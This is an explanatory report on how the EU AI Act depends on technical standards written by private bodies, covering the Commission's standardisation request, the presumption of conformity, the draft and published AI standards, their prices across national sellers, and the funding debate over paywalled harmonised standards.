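# Paywalled technical standards and public scrutiny of AI safety requirements

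## How does the EU AI Act rely on standards written by private bodies?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, exam scoring, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

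The Act sets out in broad terms what such systems must achieve. Much of the detail is to come from technical standards, which are documents that set requirements or methods for a product, process or organisation. Committees agree on the text, and a standards body publishes it. Most of these bodies are private associations that own the copyright and usually sell the standards. Anyone who wants to know in detail what the law expects of an AI company may therefore have to buy some of them.

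### The standards bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both in Geneva, write standards for use worldwide. The IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and ISO covers most other fields. They work jointly on information technology, so AI standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI, carry both names. Neither is a government agency. ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country, such as DIN in Germany, AFNOR in France and SIS in Sweden.

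EU law recognises three European standardisation organisations. CEN covers most fields, CENELEC covers electrotechnical products, and ETSI covers telecommunications. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national bodies from EU countries and some of their neighbours, while ETSI also admits companies directly. When the EU wants standards to support a law, the European Commission, the EU's executive, asks these organisations to write them.

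Under arrangements such as the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, the European standards bodies can adopt an international standard in full, with its text unchanged, or refer to it in a standard of their own, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions about AI standards. Their national members then have to issue each European standard as a national one and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. Each adoption adds a prefix to the standard's name, so ISO 9001, on quality management, becomes EN ISO 9001 at European level and DIN EN ISO 9001 in Germany. EVS, the Estonian national body, issues EN 18286, which originated as a European standard, as EVS-EN 18286. Buyers normally deal with one of these national bodies, regardless of who wrote the standard.

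### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

This division of labour predates the AI Act. Since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements", according to the European Ombudsman, and harmonised standards have supplied the technical detail. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The arrangement appeals to legislatures because engineers who know the products write the test methods, and a committee can revise a method without lawmakers having to amend the law.

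The process begins with a standardisation request, which the standards bodies are free to decline. The European Commission sent its first AI request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, a year before the Act was final, with a deadline of April 2025. They accepted, then reported significant delays. The Commission's replacement request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), moved the deadline to 31 August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates, according to the implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

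The 2025 request, which is public, requires standards to include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. Each standard must also have an annex, Annex Z, that matches its clauses to the Act's provisions and lists any relevant requirement the standard does not cover. The Commission told the drafters to avoid chains of normative references, in which users need a second standard to apply the first, and the second depends on a third.

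The drafters may build on ISO and IEC texts only where these fit the Act's purpose and definitions. The European Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system the Act requires, so it asked for a new European standard.

JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join it through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings as counsellors and observers but do not write the text. The openness of this stage is disputed, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, pressed the Commission on it in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

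Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission assesses whether it meets the request and accurately reflects the Act. If so, the Commission adopts a decision citing the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The Journal prints the standard's number and title but not its text. This citation gives the standard legal effect. Under Article 40 of the Act, reproduced as amended in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, high-risk systems that conform to a cited standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the Act's requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them. Lawyers call this the presumption of conformity.

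So far, only one AI Act standard has been both published and cited. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems, on 30 July 2026. The citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The other standards were still in development that month.

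Article 40 is inconsistent about whether the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems covers the duty to run a quality management system. Its first paragraph applies the presumption to Section 2 of the Act's third chapter, which contains Articles 8 to 15, but the duty is in Article 17, which belongs to Section 3. A sentence that the EU added to Article 40 in 2026 refers to a presumption of conformity with both sections. The legislators therefore seem to have assumed the wider reach, but they left the first paragraph unchanged.

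### What the standards have to supply

The Commission's request covers ten areas, each tied to a provision of the Act.

| Area | AI Act | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Article 9 | Identifying and reducing risks over the system's whole life |
| Data governance | Article 10 | Quality of the data for training, validation and testing |
| Record keeping | Article 12 | Automatic logs of the system's operation |
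| Transparency | Article 13 | Information for the organisations that use the system |
| Human oversight | Article 14 | Means for people to supervise the system |
| Accuracy | Article 15(3) | How well the system performs its task |
| Robustness | Article 15(4) | Resilience to errors and faults |
| Cybersecurity | Article 15(5) | Resilience to attack |
| Quality management | Article 17 | The provider's internal procedures, including monitoring after sale |
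| Conformity assessment | Article 43 | How to check a system or a provider against the rules |

Technical documentation (Article 11) has no standard of its own. The Commission wants the other standards to cover it, mainly the one on quality management.

The Act itself specifies little, as its rules on accuracy show. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions for use must declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics used. The article gives no figure, metric or test method, but it obliges the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods in cooperation with bodies such as metrology authorities.

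Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 50 of them are suitable. A CV-sorting tool that rejects everybody is right 950 times, so it is 95% accurate but useless. Another tool finds 45 of the 50 suitable people but also lets through 95 unsuitable ones. It makes 100 mistakes, so it is only 90% accurate, though any employer would prefer it. Somebody has to decide which measure counts, what score is good enough, whose applications go into the test, and whether the tool must do equally well for women and men, because the words "appropriate level of accuracy" don't specify any of this.

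The Commission's request goes further, defining accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed. It distinguishes this from "statistical accuracy", the share of right answers in the example above. The standard must require providers to select, declare, measure and validate their metrics and levels, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. "Where justified", it must also set out metrics for particular kinds of system. Under this wording, the committee could write firm tests for CV-sorting tools, or a procedure by which each provider picks a metric and records the reasons. These options would protect job applicants very differently, and only someone with the text of the standard can tell which one the committee chose.

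Some vagueness in the law is defensible, since Article 15 applies to both exam scoring and surgical robots, and no single threshold would suit both. But *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity, and the aai-institute's guide for engineers, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, notes that the Act does not clearly define any of the three terms in the guide's title.

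### Why a voluntary standard carries weight

A provider (the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name) does not have to use a harmonised standard. It may meet the Act's requirements in another way and prove that it has done so. In practice, following a standard is an advantage because the presumption of conformity, as the European Commission puts it, shifts the burden of proof, so that public authorities have to disprove conformity. For example, a company that follows a cited accuracy standard can point to it instead of having to defend a test of its own design. Few compliance departments would readily give up this advantage, although an authority can rebut the presumption and it applies only to the requirements the standard covers.

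Common specifications are technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself as a fallback when suitable harmonised standards are missing. According to a recital in the copy of the Act on Springlex, this can happen, for instance, because the standards are late, depart from the request or neglect fundamental rights. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, and because the Commission adopts them as legal acts, their full text is free to read in the Official Journal.

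Standards also affect who checks a system before it goes on sale. The rules in Article 43 differ by type of system (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 43*, with the 2026 amendments).

A provider of a biometric system, such as remote face recognition or emotion recognition, may assess the system itself only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications where these exist. It may also choose to use a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. If the provider has applied the standards only in part, or if neither standards nor common specifications are available, it must use a notified body. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

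For the other uses that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, education and credit scoring, providers always assess their own compliance, whether or not they follow harmonised standards. Standards are arguably more important for these uses, because no outside assessor checks a product such as a CV-sorting tool before it reaches the market. A provider that relies on a standard is therefore judging its own compliance against a document that the people its product affects may never have read.

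A third rule applies to AI in products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I. The provider follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law. Some of those laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards for the product. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. A quality management standard alone does not meet that condition.

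### The amended timetable

The EU postponed parts of the Act partly because these formally voluntary standards were late, which is the strongest evidence of how far the Act depends on them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates in July 2026. Its recitals give the delay in standards as a reason, along with the slow creation of national authorities and the lack of other guidance. The requirements for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Article 40 has applied since 2 August 2026, so the Commission was able to cite a standard more than a year before any provider has to meet the requirements.

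Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Even without such changes, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 40 also allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as chatbots. The European Parliament notes that the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. The Commission instead directs developers of those models to a code of practice, which brings no presumption of conformity. More standards are expected for high-risk systems. The existing request expires on 28 February 2027, and the 2026 amendments require the Commission to ask the European standardisation organisations for further documents to help companies comply with the AI Act and the Annex I product laws together.

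## Which AI standards would a reader need, and what do they cost?

A reader would need about ten European standards to get the full technical detail behind the AI Act's high-risk requirements. In late 2026 only EN 18286, on quality management, was on sale in final form. A copy cost €32.24 from EVS (2026) in Estonia on 27 November and at least €149.80 from DIN (2026) in Germany on 1 August. The others are still drafts, so any estimate of their prices must start from those of comparable documents.

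### The European standards

Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an inventory from a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 documents that JTC 21 had published by July 2026 and 35 more that it was working on. Some, such as EN 18274 on the competence of professional AI ethicists, have little to do with complying with the Act. The table shows the documents whose subjects match the areas in the Commission's request. "prEN" marks a draft, and public enquiry is the stage at which national standards bodies open a draft to comments.

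| Standard | Subject | AI Act | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Article 17 | Published in July, cited in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Article 9 | Draft, sent to public enquiry in May |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Article 10 | Draft |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Article 10 | Draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Article 12 | Draft |
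| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Article 13 | Draft |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Article 14 | Draft |
| No separate number in the July inventory | Accuracy and robustness | Article 15(3) and (4) | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Article 15(5) | Draft, sent to public enquiry in May |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Article 43 | Draft |

The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. The next standard may be CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity. Its catalogue entry forecasts publication on 12 January 2027, but such forecasts have often slipped. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission reviewed a working draft of prEN 18282 in late 2025 and asked for so many improvements that the drafting team rewrote it. The European Trade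 Union Confederation (ETUC) takes part in JTC 21 and runs the newsletter's secretariat.

Article 10 has two standards because data quality and bias are separate problems. The dataset standard is meant to define how to measure whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct, and the bias standard is meant to set requirements for assessing and treating bias in AI systems. In December 2025, ETUC described the bias standard's scope as including bias unwanted by the provider and the organisation using the system, "according to their specification of the AI system". A rejected job applicant might reasonably ask how much that wording leaves to the company, and would need to read the standard's clauses to find out, because a one-line catalogue description isn't enough.

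Standards for accuracy and robustness are the hardest to trace. In December 2025 JTC 21 planned to cover both subjects in part 2 of prEN 18229, and logging, transparency and human oversight together in part 1. By July 2026 the Portail Qualité inventory listed logging, transparency and human oversight as separate parts, with transparency as part 2, so "prEN 18229-2" in an older document may refer to the planned accuracy and robustness standard. The inventory's list of major projects included no general standard on accuracy and robustness, but did include narrower ones, such as prEN 18281 on evaluating computer vision systems.

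JTC 21 is also writing CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, which will explain how the standards relate to each other and to the Act. It will contain no requirements and provide no presumption of conformity.

### The international standards that companies already use

While the European standards are unfinished, companies can work with international ones. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, known as SC 42, had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was developing 48 more. Three of them come up constantly in discussions of AI compliance:

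- ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures by which an organisation governs its use or development of AI. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets them.
- ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks.
- ISO/IEC 22989 defines concepts and terms.

Other standards cover particular tasks. The ISO/IEC 5259 series deals with data quality, and the ISO/IEC 24029 series with the robustness of neural networks. ISO/IEC 42005 covers impact assessment, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

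CEN and CENELEC have adopted several of these as European standards, including 42001 and 23894, but adoption doesn't give a standard legal effect under the AI Act. The Estonian shop lists the AI Act as the related law for EN 18286 but lists "None" for the European edition of 42001. In its entry for NSAI's *I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), the edition from Ireland's national body, the Irish shop warns buyers to check whether a standard has been cited.

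A company with a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 has therefore done some of the work Article 17 requires but can't rely on the certificate to satisfy the article. In a July 2026 webinar, BSI (2026), the British national body, compared the article's requirements with 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. BSI marked both standards as offering nothing for the strategy for regulatory compliance, including conformity assessment, that Article 17 requires. Reading 42001 is still reasonable for a researcher, because companies may cite it as evidence of responsible practice, but EN 18286 is the better purchase for judging compliance with the Act.

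### Chains of normative references

Normative references can make a standard more expensive to use than its own price suggests. If a standard on accuracy required providers to run a test "in accordance with" a second document, a reader would need that document to learn what the test was. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, has ISO/IEC 22989 as a normative reference for its vocabulary.

EN 18286 seems to avoid this problem. The draft that went to public enquiry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists no normative references and gives its definitions in full, including those taken from ISO documents. This fits the Commission's instruction to avoid chains of references and means a company can apply the standard without buying another.

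A reader trying to judge a company may still need other standards. The draft's introduction refers to an annex of prEN 18228, the risk management standard, for more on fundamental rights. Another annex describes how EN 18286 interacts with the other harmonised standards, and two more compare its clauses with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. All of this is formally optional, but Article 17 makes the risk management system part of the quality management system, so a reader checking whether a provider handles risks properly will want the risk standard as well.

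The draft's annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights is labelled "informative", which in standards language means that it offers guidance without adding requirements. A trade union that had read only an accurate summary, such as "EN 18286 covers consultation", would still need the body of the standard to find out what a company must do.

Later standards may have longer chains of references. ISO and the IEC are preparing several documents that JTC 21 counts as supporting its own work. One is ISO/IEC 24970 on logging, which StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence* lists as a final draft. If the European logging standard included a normative reference to ISO/IEC 24970, readers would need both. The extra cost would depend heavily on whether CEN and CENELEC had adopted the ISO/IEC document, because sellers price adopted editions differently from ISO/IEC originals.

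### One text at many prices

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best standard for comparing prices because many shops sell it. The original edition from ISO (2023) and the IEC has 51 pages. National bodies sell that edition alongside their own adoptions, such as the Irish one and SIS's *SS-ISO/IEC 42001:2024* (2024) in Sweden. An adoption has a different cover and usually an extra foreword, but the technical text is identical. Prices below are for a PDF.

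| Publisher of the edition | Seller | Price | Date checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | ISO, Geneva | CHF 225 | 23 June 2026 |
| ISO and IEC | DIN Media, Germany | €257.60 with VAT | 6 July 2026 |
| ISO and IEC | EVS, Estonia | €300.13 with VAT | 1 April 2026 |
| ISO and IEC | SIS, Sweden | SEK 2,790 | September 2025 |
| SIS | SIS, Sweden | SEK 1,820 | September 2025 |
| NSAI | Standards.ie, Ireland | €82.00 without VAT | 7 June 2026 |
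| EVS | EVS, Estonia | €32.24 with VAT | 1 December 2026 |

EVS charges more than nine times as much for the ISO edition as for its own adoption of the same text. The gap was smaller in Sweden, where the adoption was about a third cheaper than the ISO edition.

Much of the price difference between countries comes from which edition the buyer chooses. Without VAT, the ISO edition costs €240.75 in Germany and about €242 in Estonia, while the Estonian adoption costs €26 and the Irish one €82. This suggests that national bodies keep close to ISO's price when they resell its edition but set their own prices for their adoptions. A buyer who searches for "ISO/IEC 42001" and clicks on the first result will probably buy the ISO edition without knowing that a cheaper one exists.

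Resellers' prices widen the range. ISO Quality Services sells the British edition, *BS ISO/IEC 42001:2026*, for £185, which it calls a discounted rate. Another reseller, en-standard.eu, charges US$431.86 for BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), which is 64 pages long in the British layout. Intertek Inform sells a paper copy of Norwegian Standards' *NS-ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) for US$137.86 before tax.

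Related standards cost somewhat less, mostly because they are shorter. En-standard.eu sells ISO's 26-page edition of 23894 for €142.56. DIN (2025) sells the 22-page German adoption of ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, for €90.50. ISO also offers bundles, including the *Responsible AI governance and impact standards package*, which combines 42001 with 42005, on impact assessment, for CHF 365, a 10% discount.

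JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 for the Act, so it has no separate ISO edition. The lowest German price is still more than four and a half times the Estonian one. DIN's edition is in German, so a cheaper English copy may not help much if a reader needs the German text.

Access to the drafts is similarly uneven. DIN's sales arm charged €143.40 for the 55-page *Artificial intelligence* (DIN, 2025), the enquiry draft of EN 18286. NEN (2025), the Dutch national body, let anyone with a free account view the same draft, and the Greek body displayed the text of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) on its comment site. A draft can show readers a standard's structure, but it is a poor basis for accusing a company of a breach because JTC 21 can change any clause before publication.

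### What a buyer may do with a copy

The price of a PDF normally covers one user. The Irish shop also sells the ISO edition of 42001 in versions for three, five or nine users. The IEC's shop has separate networking options for customers who want to share publications with colleagues. En-standard.eu sells the British edition as a protected PDF that the buyer may print once.

ISO's copyright notice in 42001 prohibits copying the standard or posting it on the internet or an intranet without written permission, except as "required in the context of its implementation". The exception helps a company that needs to put a requirement into its internal procedures. A charity that studies companies isn't implementing the standard, so it would have more trouble relying on the exception to put a copy on its shared drive.

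Many researchers would now want to use an AI model to analyse a long technical document, but some sellers restrict this too. DIN Media's *Import and use of standards in ChatGPT and AI* says the company's terms don't permit using standards in AI systems. The company planned to offer a separate AI licence from the end of 2025, on request by email. Its *Updated General Terms and Conditions (GTC)* add rules for an "AI Assistant" function in its own online services. Under the restriction, an NGO that bought EN 18286 from DIN Media couldn't upload the file to a chatbot and ask where a company's published documentation fell short of the standard.

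EU copyright law limits sellers' power to prohibit text and data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of material). The 2019 copyright directive allows research organisations to do this for scientific research on works they can lawfully access, and a contract can't remove that right. Other users may also mine works, unless the publisher has expressly reserved that right. A university could therefore buy the standards and search them by computer for, say, every clause that lets a provider choose its own threshold. An advocacy group whose main purpose isn't research would have to check the seller's terms first.

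### What a small NGO would pay

Suppose a small NGO wants to check how recruitment software companies comply with the Act. It starts with EN 18286. If the published edition, like the enquiry draft, has no normative references, the NGO needs only that document. A copy for one reader costs €32.24 in Estonia or €149.80 in Germany.

The calculation for the whole set assumes ten documents, one for each row of the first table. Nine of them have no final price, so the calculation uses the price of EN 18286 in the same country for each. This is a fair guess for Estonia, because EVS charges the same for its editions of EN 18286 and 42001. The calculation for five readers assumes five single-user copies of each document.

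| Purchase | One reader | Five readers |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, Estonia | €32.24 | €161.20 |
| EN 18286, Germany | €149.80 | €749.00 |
| All ten standards, Estonia | €322.40 | €1,612.00 |
| All ten standards, Germany | €1,498.00 | €7,490.00 |

The German total is probably somewhat high, because some of the standards may be short. If all nine unpublished standards cost €90.50, like the 22-page German edition of ISO/IEC 25059, one reader would pay €964.30 for the set. The five-reader totals are also upper limits, since a licence for several users may cost less than separate copies.

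Normative references could raise the totals again. Suppose the nine unpublished standards required three ISO/IEC documents that CEN and CENELEC had not adopted. EVS, the Estonian shop, sells ISO's edition of 42006, on certification bodies, for €212.09. At that price, the three documents would add €636.27 to the €322.40 that one reader would pay for the ten European standards, bringing the total to €958.67. Five readers with separate copies would pay €4,793.35. If CEN and CENELEC had adopted the three documents and EVS charged its usual €32.24 for each, they would add less than €100 per reader.

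Readers can also spend less. EVS sells a paper copy of EN 18286 for the same €32.24, and five colleagues can share it without reproducing it. EVS also lets customers browse the standard from €2.48, which may be enough to check a single clause. At these prices, cost alone would rarely stop a funded organisation from reading one standard. It is a more serious obstacle for volunteers, journalists who need an answer the same day, and groups that want several people to work on the full set in German.

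The NGO will probably also have to buy some of the standards more than once. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that passes public enquiry can skip the final vote. If it does, JTC 21 starts preparing a new version as soon as the standard is published and addresses the comments there.

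## Why do standards bodies charge, and how much do they depend on sales?

Standards bodies charge because sales cover a large part of their running costs. ISO and the IEC each get a little under half of their income from sales. In Europe, national bodies do most of the selling, so they would bear most of the loss if standards became free. Their finances differ widely.

### From the buyer to the committee

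DIN's edition of EN 18286 costs €149.80, of which €9.80 is VAT. The remaining €140 goes to the German seller, and the JTC 21 experts who wrote the text get none of it.

CEN and CENELEC hold the copyright in their standards, so they can decide who may distribute the texts and on what terms. They leave sales and pricing to their national members (Kanevskaia, 2024, *Is it really all about the money?*), which is why German and Estonian prices differ. Companies tend to buy from their own national body rather than a cheaper one abroad, so a low price in Estonia probably puts little pressure on DIN, the German body. Some of the buyer's money reaches CEN and CENELEC indirectly, through the fees their members pay.

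ISO and the IEC also let their members sell standards, but they take a royalty on those sales and run their own shops. The IEC's shop makes only "passive" sales, to avoid competing with its member national committees. The audited accounts of the IEC (2026) show where the IEC's money came from in 2025 and how much of it went back to those committees.

| Source of IEC sales income, 2025 | Received | Passed on to national committees |
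|---|---|---|
| The IEC's own shop | CHF 6.4 million | CHF 3.6 million |
| Royalties from resellers | CHF 14.3 million | CHF 8.2 million |
| Royalties from national committees' own sales | CHF 8.6 million | None |
| Total | CHF 29.3 million | CHF 11.8 million |

About CHF 57 of every CHF 100 spent in the IEC's shop therefore goes to national committees. In the same year, the committees paid the IEC CHF 12.0 million in dues for its standards work. As a group, they received almost as much in royalties as they paid in dues, although the balance will differ from country to country. If sales stopped, the IEC would lose its share of the revenue, and its members would lose royalties that now help them pay their dues.

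Employers, rather than standards bodies, pay the salaries and often the travel of most people who write standards. The IEC relies on about 30,000 experts and employs 157 people. If each expert gave only five working days a year, worth CHF 800 a day, their time would be worth CHF 120 million, about three times the IEC's entire spending in 2025. The price of a standard therefore helps to pay for the organisation around the committees, including IT systems and the staff who manage drafts, rather than for most of the writing. The IEC spent CHF 25.3 million on staff in 2025, of which CHF 7.2 million was for standards development.

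Kanevskaia asks whether the experts who write standards should hold the copyright instead of the standards organisations. Copyright normally begins with the author of an original work, and the EU's courts have not decided who the author of a harmonised standard is.

### How much of the income comes from sales

ISO's *Shaping the future through standards* gives its accounts for 2024, and the IEC's performance report (2026) covers 2025. The sales figures below exclude what each organisation passes on to its members.

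| Income | ISO, 2024 | IEC, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and royalties | CHF 22.0 million (44%) | CHF 17.2 million (48%) |
| Membership fees | CHF 22.6 million (45%) | CHF 13.2 million (37%) |
| Conformity assessment | None listed | CHF 5.2 million (14%) |
| Funds for capacity building and strategy | CHF 5.3 million (11%) | None listed |
| Other | None listed | CHF 0.5 million (1%) |
| Total | CHF 49.9 million | CHF 36.1 million |

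Conformity assessment here means the IEC's international schemes for testing and certifying products. Sales and royalties make up about 58% of the IEC's income if income from these schemes is excluded. The schemes earned only CHF 66,000 from training.

Neither organisation is making much money. ISO had an operating surplus of CHF 40,000 in 2024, and the IEC had an operating loss of CHF 3.4 million in 2025, when it invested heavily in IT. To replace all their sales income with membership fees, ISO would have to roughly double its fees and the IEC raise its own by 130%. The IEC has introduced what it calls new revenue measures. ISO's plan for 2025 included a review of its business model, according to the Japanese standards association (JSA Group, 2025).

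Kanevskaia repeats an estimate from earlier legal scholarship that sales of harmonised standards provide only about 4.6% of CEN's financing. CEN's members sell the standards, so most of the revenue never appears in CEN's accounts. The figure, which critics of the paywall favour, is therefore a poor guide to how much the system as a whole depends on sales.

CEN and CENELEC also receive public money. The EU and the European Free Trade Association gave them an operating grant of €2.4 million in 2025 for their shared secretariat, according to CEN. They committed a further €5.8 million to specific projects, such as translating standards, with €4.2 million of this available to national bodies and consultants. Only one of the 16 project contracts was for work under a standardisation request, in which the Commission asks for standards to be drafted.

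Dependence on sales is hardest to estimate for national standards bodies, because they differ too much for one body's percentage to represent the rest. Luxembourg's is a public administration and Croatia's is a public institution. Others, including BSI in Britain and NSAI in Ireland, also earn income from certifying companies or products.

Estimating whether free access to harmonised standards would ruin a national standards body or barely affect it requires knowing what share of its income comes from selling standards, and what share of those sales comes from harmonised standards. Suppose a body earns half its income from sales, and harmonised standards make up a fifth of those sales. It would lose 10% of its income if nobody bought harmonised standards any more, and 5% if half the buyers kept paying for a convenient copy. A body whose sales were mostly of harmonised standards could lose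 far more.

### The case for charging

The simplest argument for charging is that users should pay for the standards they use. A company that sells recruitment software across the EU can recover the €149.80 price of a standard from its first customer. If the state paid instead, the cost would fall on taxpayers who will never read the standard, and standards bodies would have to compete with hospitals and schools for public money every year.

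Many small payments also protect a standards body from pressure by any single funder. A government that provided most of the budget, or a large corporate sponsor, could threaten to withdraw its money when a committee reached an unwelcome conclusion, but a company that buys one PDF could not exert that pressure.

Sales of popular standards also subsidise obscure ones. ISO's catalogue has more than 25,000 standards and related documents, and laws refer to only a minority of them. Some have very few buyers but matter to the people who need them. A government that paid only for the standards its laws rely on would leave the others without this subsidy.

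Industry largely supports the present system, even though it buys most of the standards. Kanevskaia notes that business groups have joined CEN and CENELEC in warning that putting standards in the public domain would damage European standardisation. Besides the sale price, they are concerned that companies, whose own technical ideas standards are often based on, might contribute less if the standards body gave up its copyright.

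### How well the case holds up

The argument that users should pay is strongest for standards that only companies use. It is weaker for harmonised standards, because the people a law protects also have reasons to read them. For example, a rejected job applicant may want to know how a CV-sorting tool should have been tested but, unlike a company, can't pass the price of the standard on to customers. Supplying a PDF to one more reader costs the publisher almost nothing, so the standards body saves almost nothing when the price deters the applicant.

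Competition does little to keep the price down. The EU's standardisation regulation allows the Commission to request standards only from CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. A buyer can choose between national editions of EN 18286 but can't buy a rival standard that gives the same presumption of conformity.

Sales revenue doesn't free standards bodies from the influence of governments or large companies, though the argument about independence has some force. Some national bodies are part of the state, as in Luxembourg, and the Croatian government confirms the members of its national body's board. Large companies can also afford to send more experts to committees, whoever pays for the secretariat. CEN reports that Bulgaria's national body invited the country's best-known consumer organisation to join in 2025, but the organisation declined for lack of money.

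Selling standards also gives standards bodies a financial interest in having the law favour their standards, since that brings in buyers. Kanevskaia observes that legislators should in principle need no financial incentive to legislate, and that such an incentive could undermine their independence. By that reasoning, a body that writes part of EU law shouldn't earn more when more people have to comply with it. However, the experts who sit on committees don't share in the proceeds, so any effect on a standard's content would have to come through management, for example in its choice of projects.

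The European Commission's *Evaluierung (Zusammenfassung) der Verordnung (EU) Nr. 1025/2012* (2025), a summary of its evaluation of the standardisation regulation, suggests that standards bodies would keep writing harmonised standards even if they couldn't sell them. It concludes that European and national bodies have a strong incentive to work on these standards whatever their business model, because the standards are important and have legal value. But a body may want to do the work and still lack the money for it. The Commission also had trouble collecting data on costs and benefits, so its conclusion is better evidence of the bodies' motives than of their ability to absorb a loss.

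Critics have done least to answer the argument that sales of popular standards subsidise obscure ones. If harmonised standards were free, standards bodies could still sell the rest of their catalogue, which would limit the lost revenue. But if harmonised standards sell unusually well because the law favours them, they may fund a disproportionate share of the subsidy.

### ETSI's free standards

ETSI keeps the copyright in its standards but provides them for free. Kanevskaia attributes this partly to its membership, which includes many private companies that pay high fees. The money comes from those who want to help write the standards.

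This arrangement suits a researcher who wants to check what a standard requires, but it may work less well for a consumer group that wants to change the standard, because the group would have to join. Kanevskaia warns that if CEN and CENELEC raised their fees to make up for lost sales, they could drive away non-commercial groups, which are already underrepresented.

ETSI deals with this problem through a discount. Four European organisations, which represent consumers, environmental groups, trade unions and small businesses, pay a reduced contribution of €2,100, according to ETSI. They are full members who can vote, propose new work and stand for office. In CEN, the same four can comment and submit formal opinions on drafts, but the national members vote. On paper, ETSI, which gives its standards away, offers these groups a stronger position than CEN does.

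Large companies nevertheless have an advantage in ETSI, because members with higher turnover pay higher fees and get more votes in weighted voting. In 2022 the Commission complained that some multinationals had acquired more votes than the bodies that represent all stakeholders. The EU then amended the standardisation regulation. Since July 2023, only representatives of national standards bodies have been able to make the main decisions on standards the Commission has requested, such as whether to adopt them.

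The danger is real, but it comes from tying votes to fees. A standards body could charge large companies more without giving them more votes, though it is less certain that they would keep paying. Telecommunications companies have a strong reason to finance free standards, because a phone is worth more when it works with other companies' networks. A company that makes CV-sorting software gains much less when its competitors read the accuracy standard. If JTC 21 adopted ETSI's model, its most likely large funders would be the AI companies whose products its standards are supposed to constrain.

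### Does free reading reduce sales?

The IEC lists "disruption of the current business model if Standards become free of charge" among the risks to its business, but does not estimate how much it could lose.

In March 2024 the EU's top court found an overriding public interest in the disclosure of four harmonised standards. Fortuna's *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc’s standards bodies' funding* reports that the applicants' law firms predicted national bodies would no longer be able to sell such documents for substantial sums. CEN and CENELEC replied that the judgment left their copyright intact. The prediction has not come true so far, as DIN and EVS are still selling EN 18286 more than two years after the ruling.

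Sales figures since the ruling show no collapse either. The IEC's net income from sales and royalties rose from CHF 16.0 million in 2024 to CHF 17.2 million in 2025, and ISO's rose by about 2% between 2023 and 2024. But these totals are weak evidence of how free reading affects sales, because they cover thousands of standards sold worldwide, nearly all of which remained behind a paywall.

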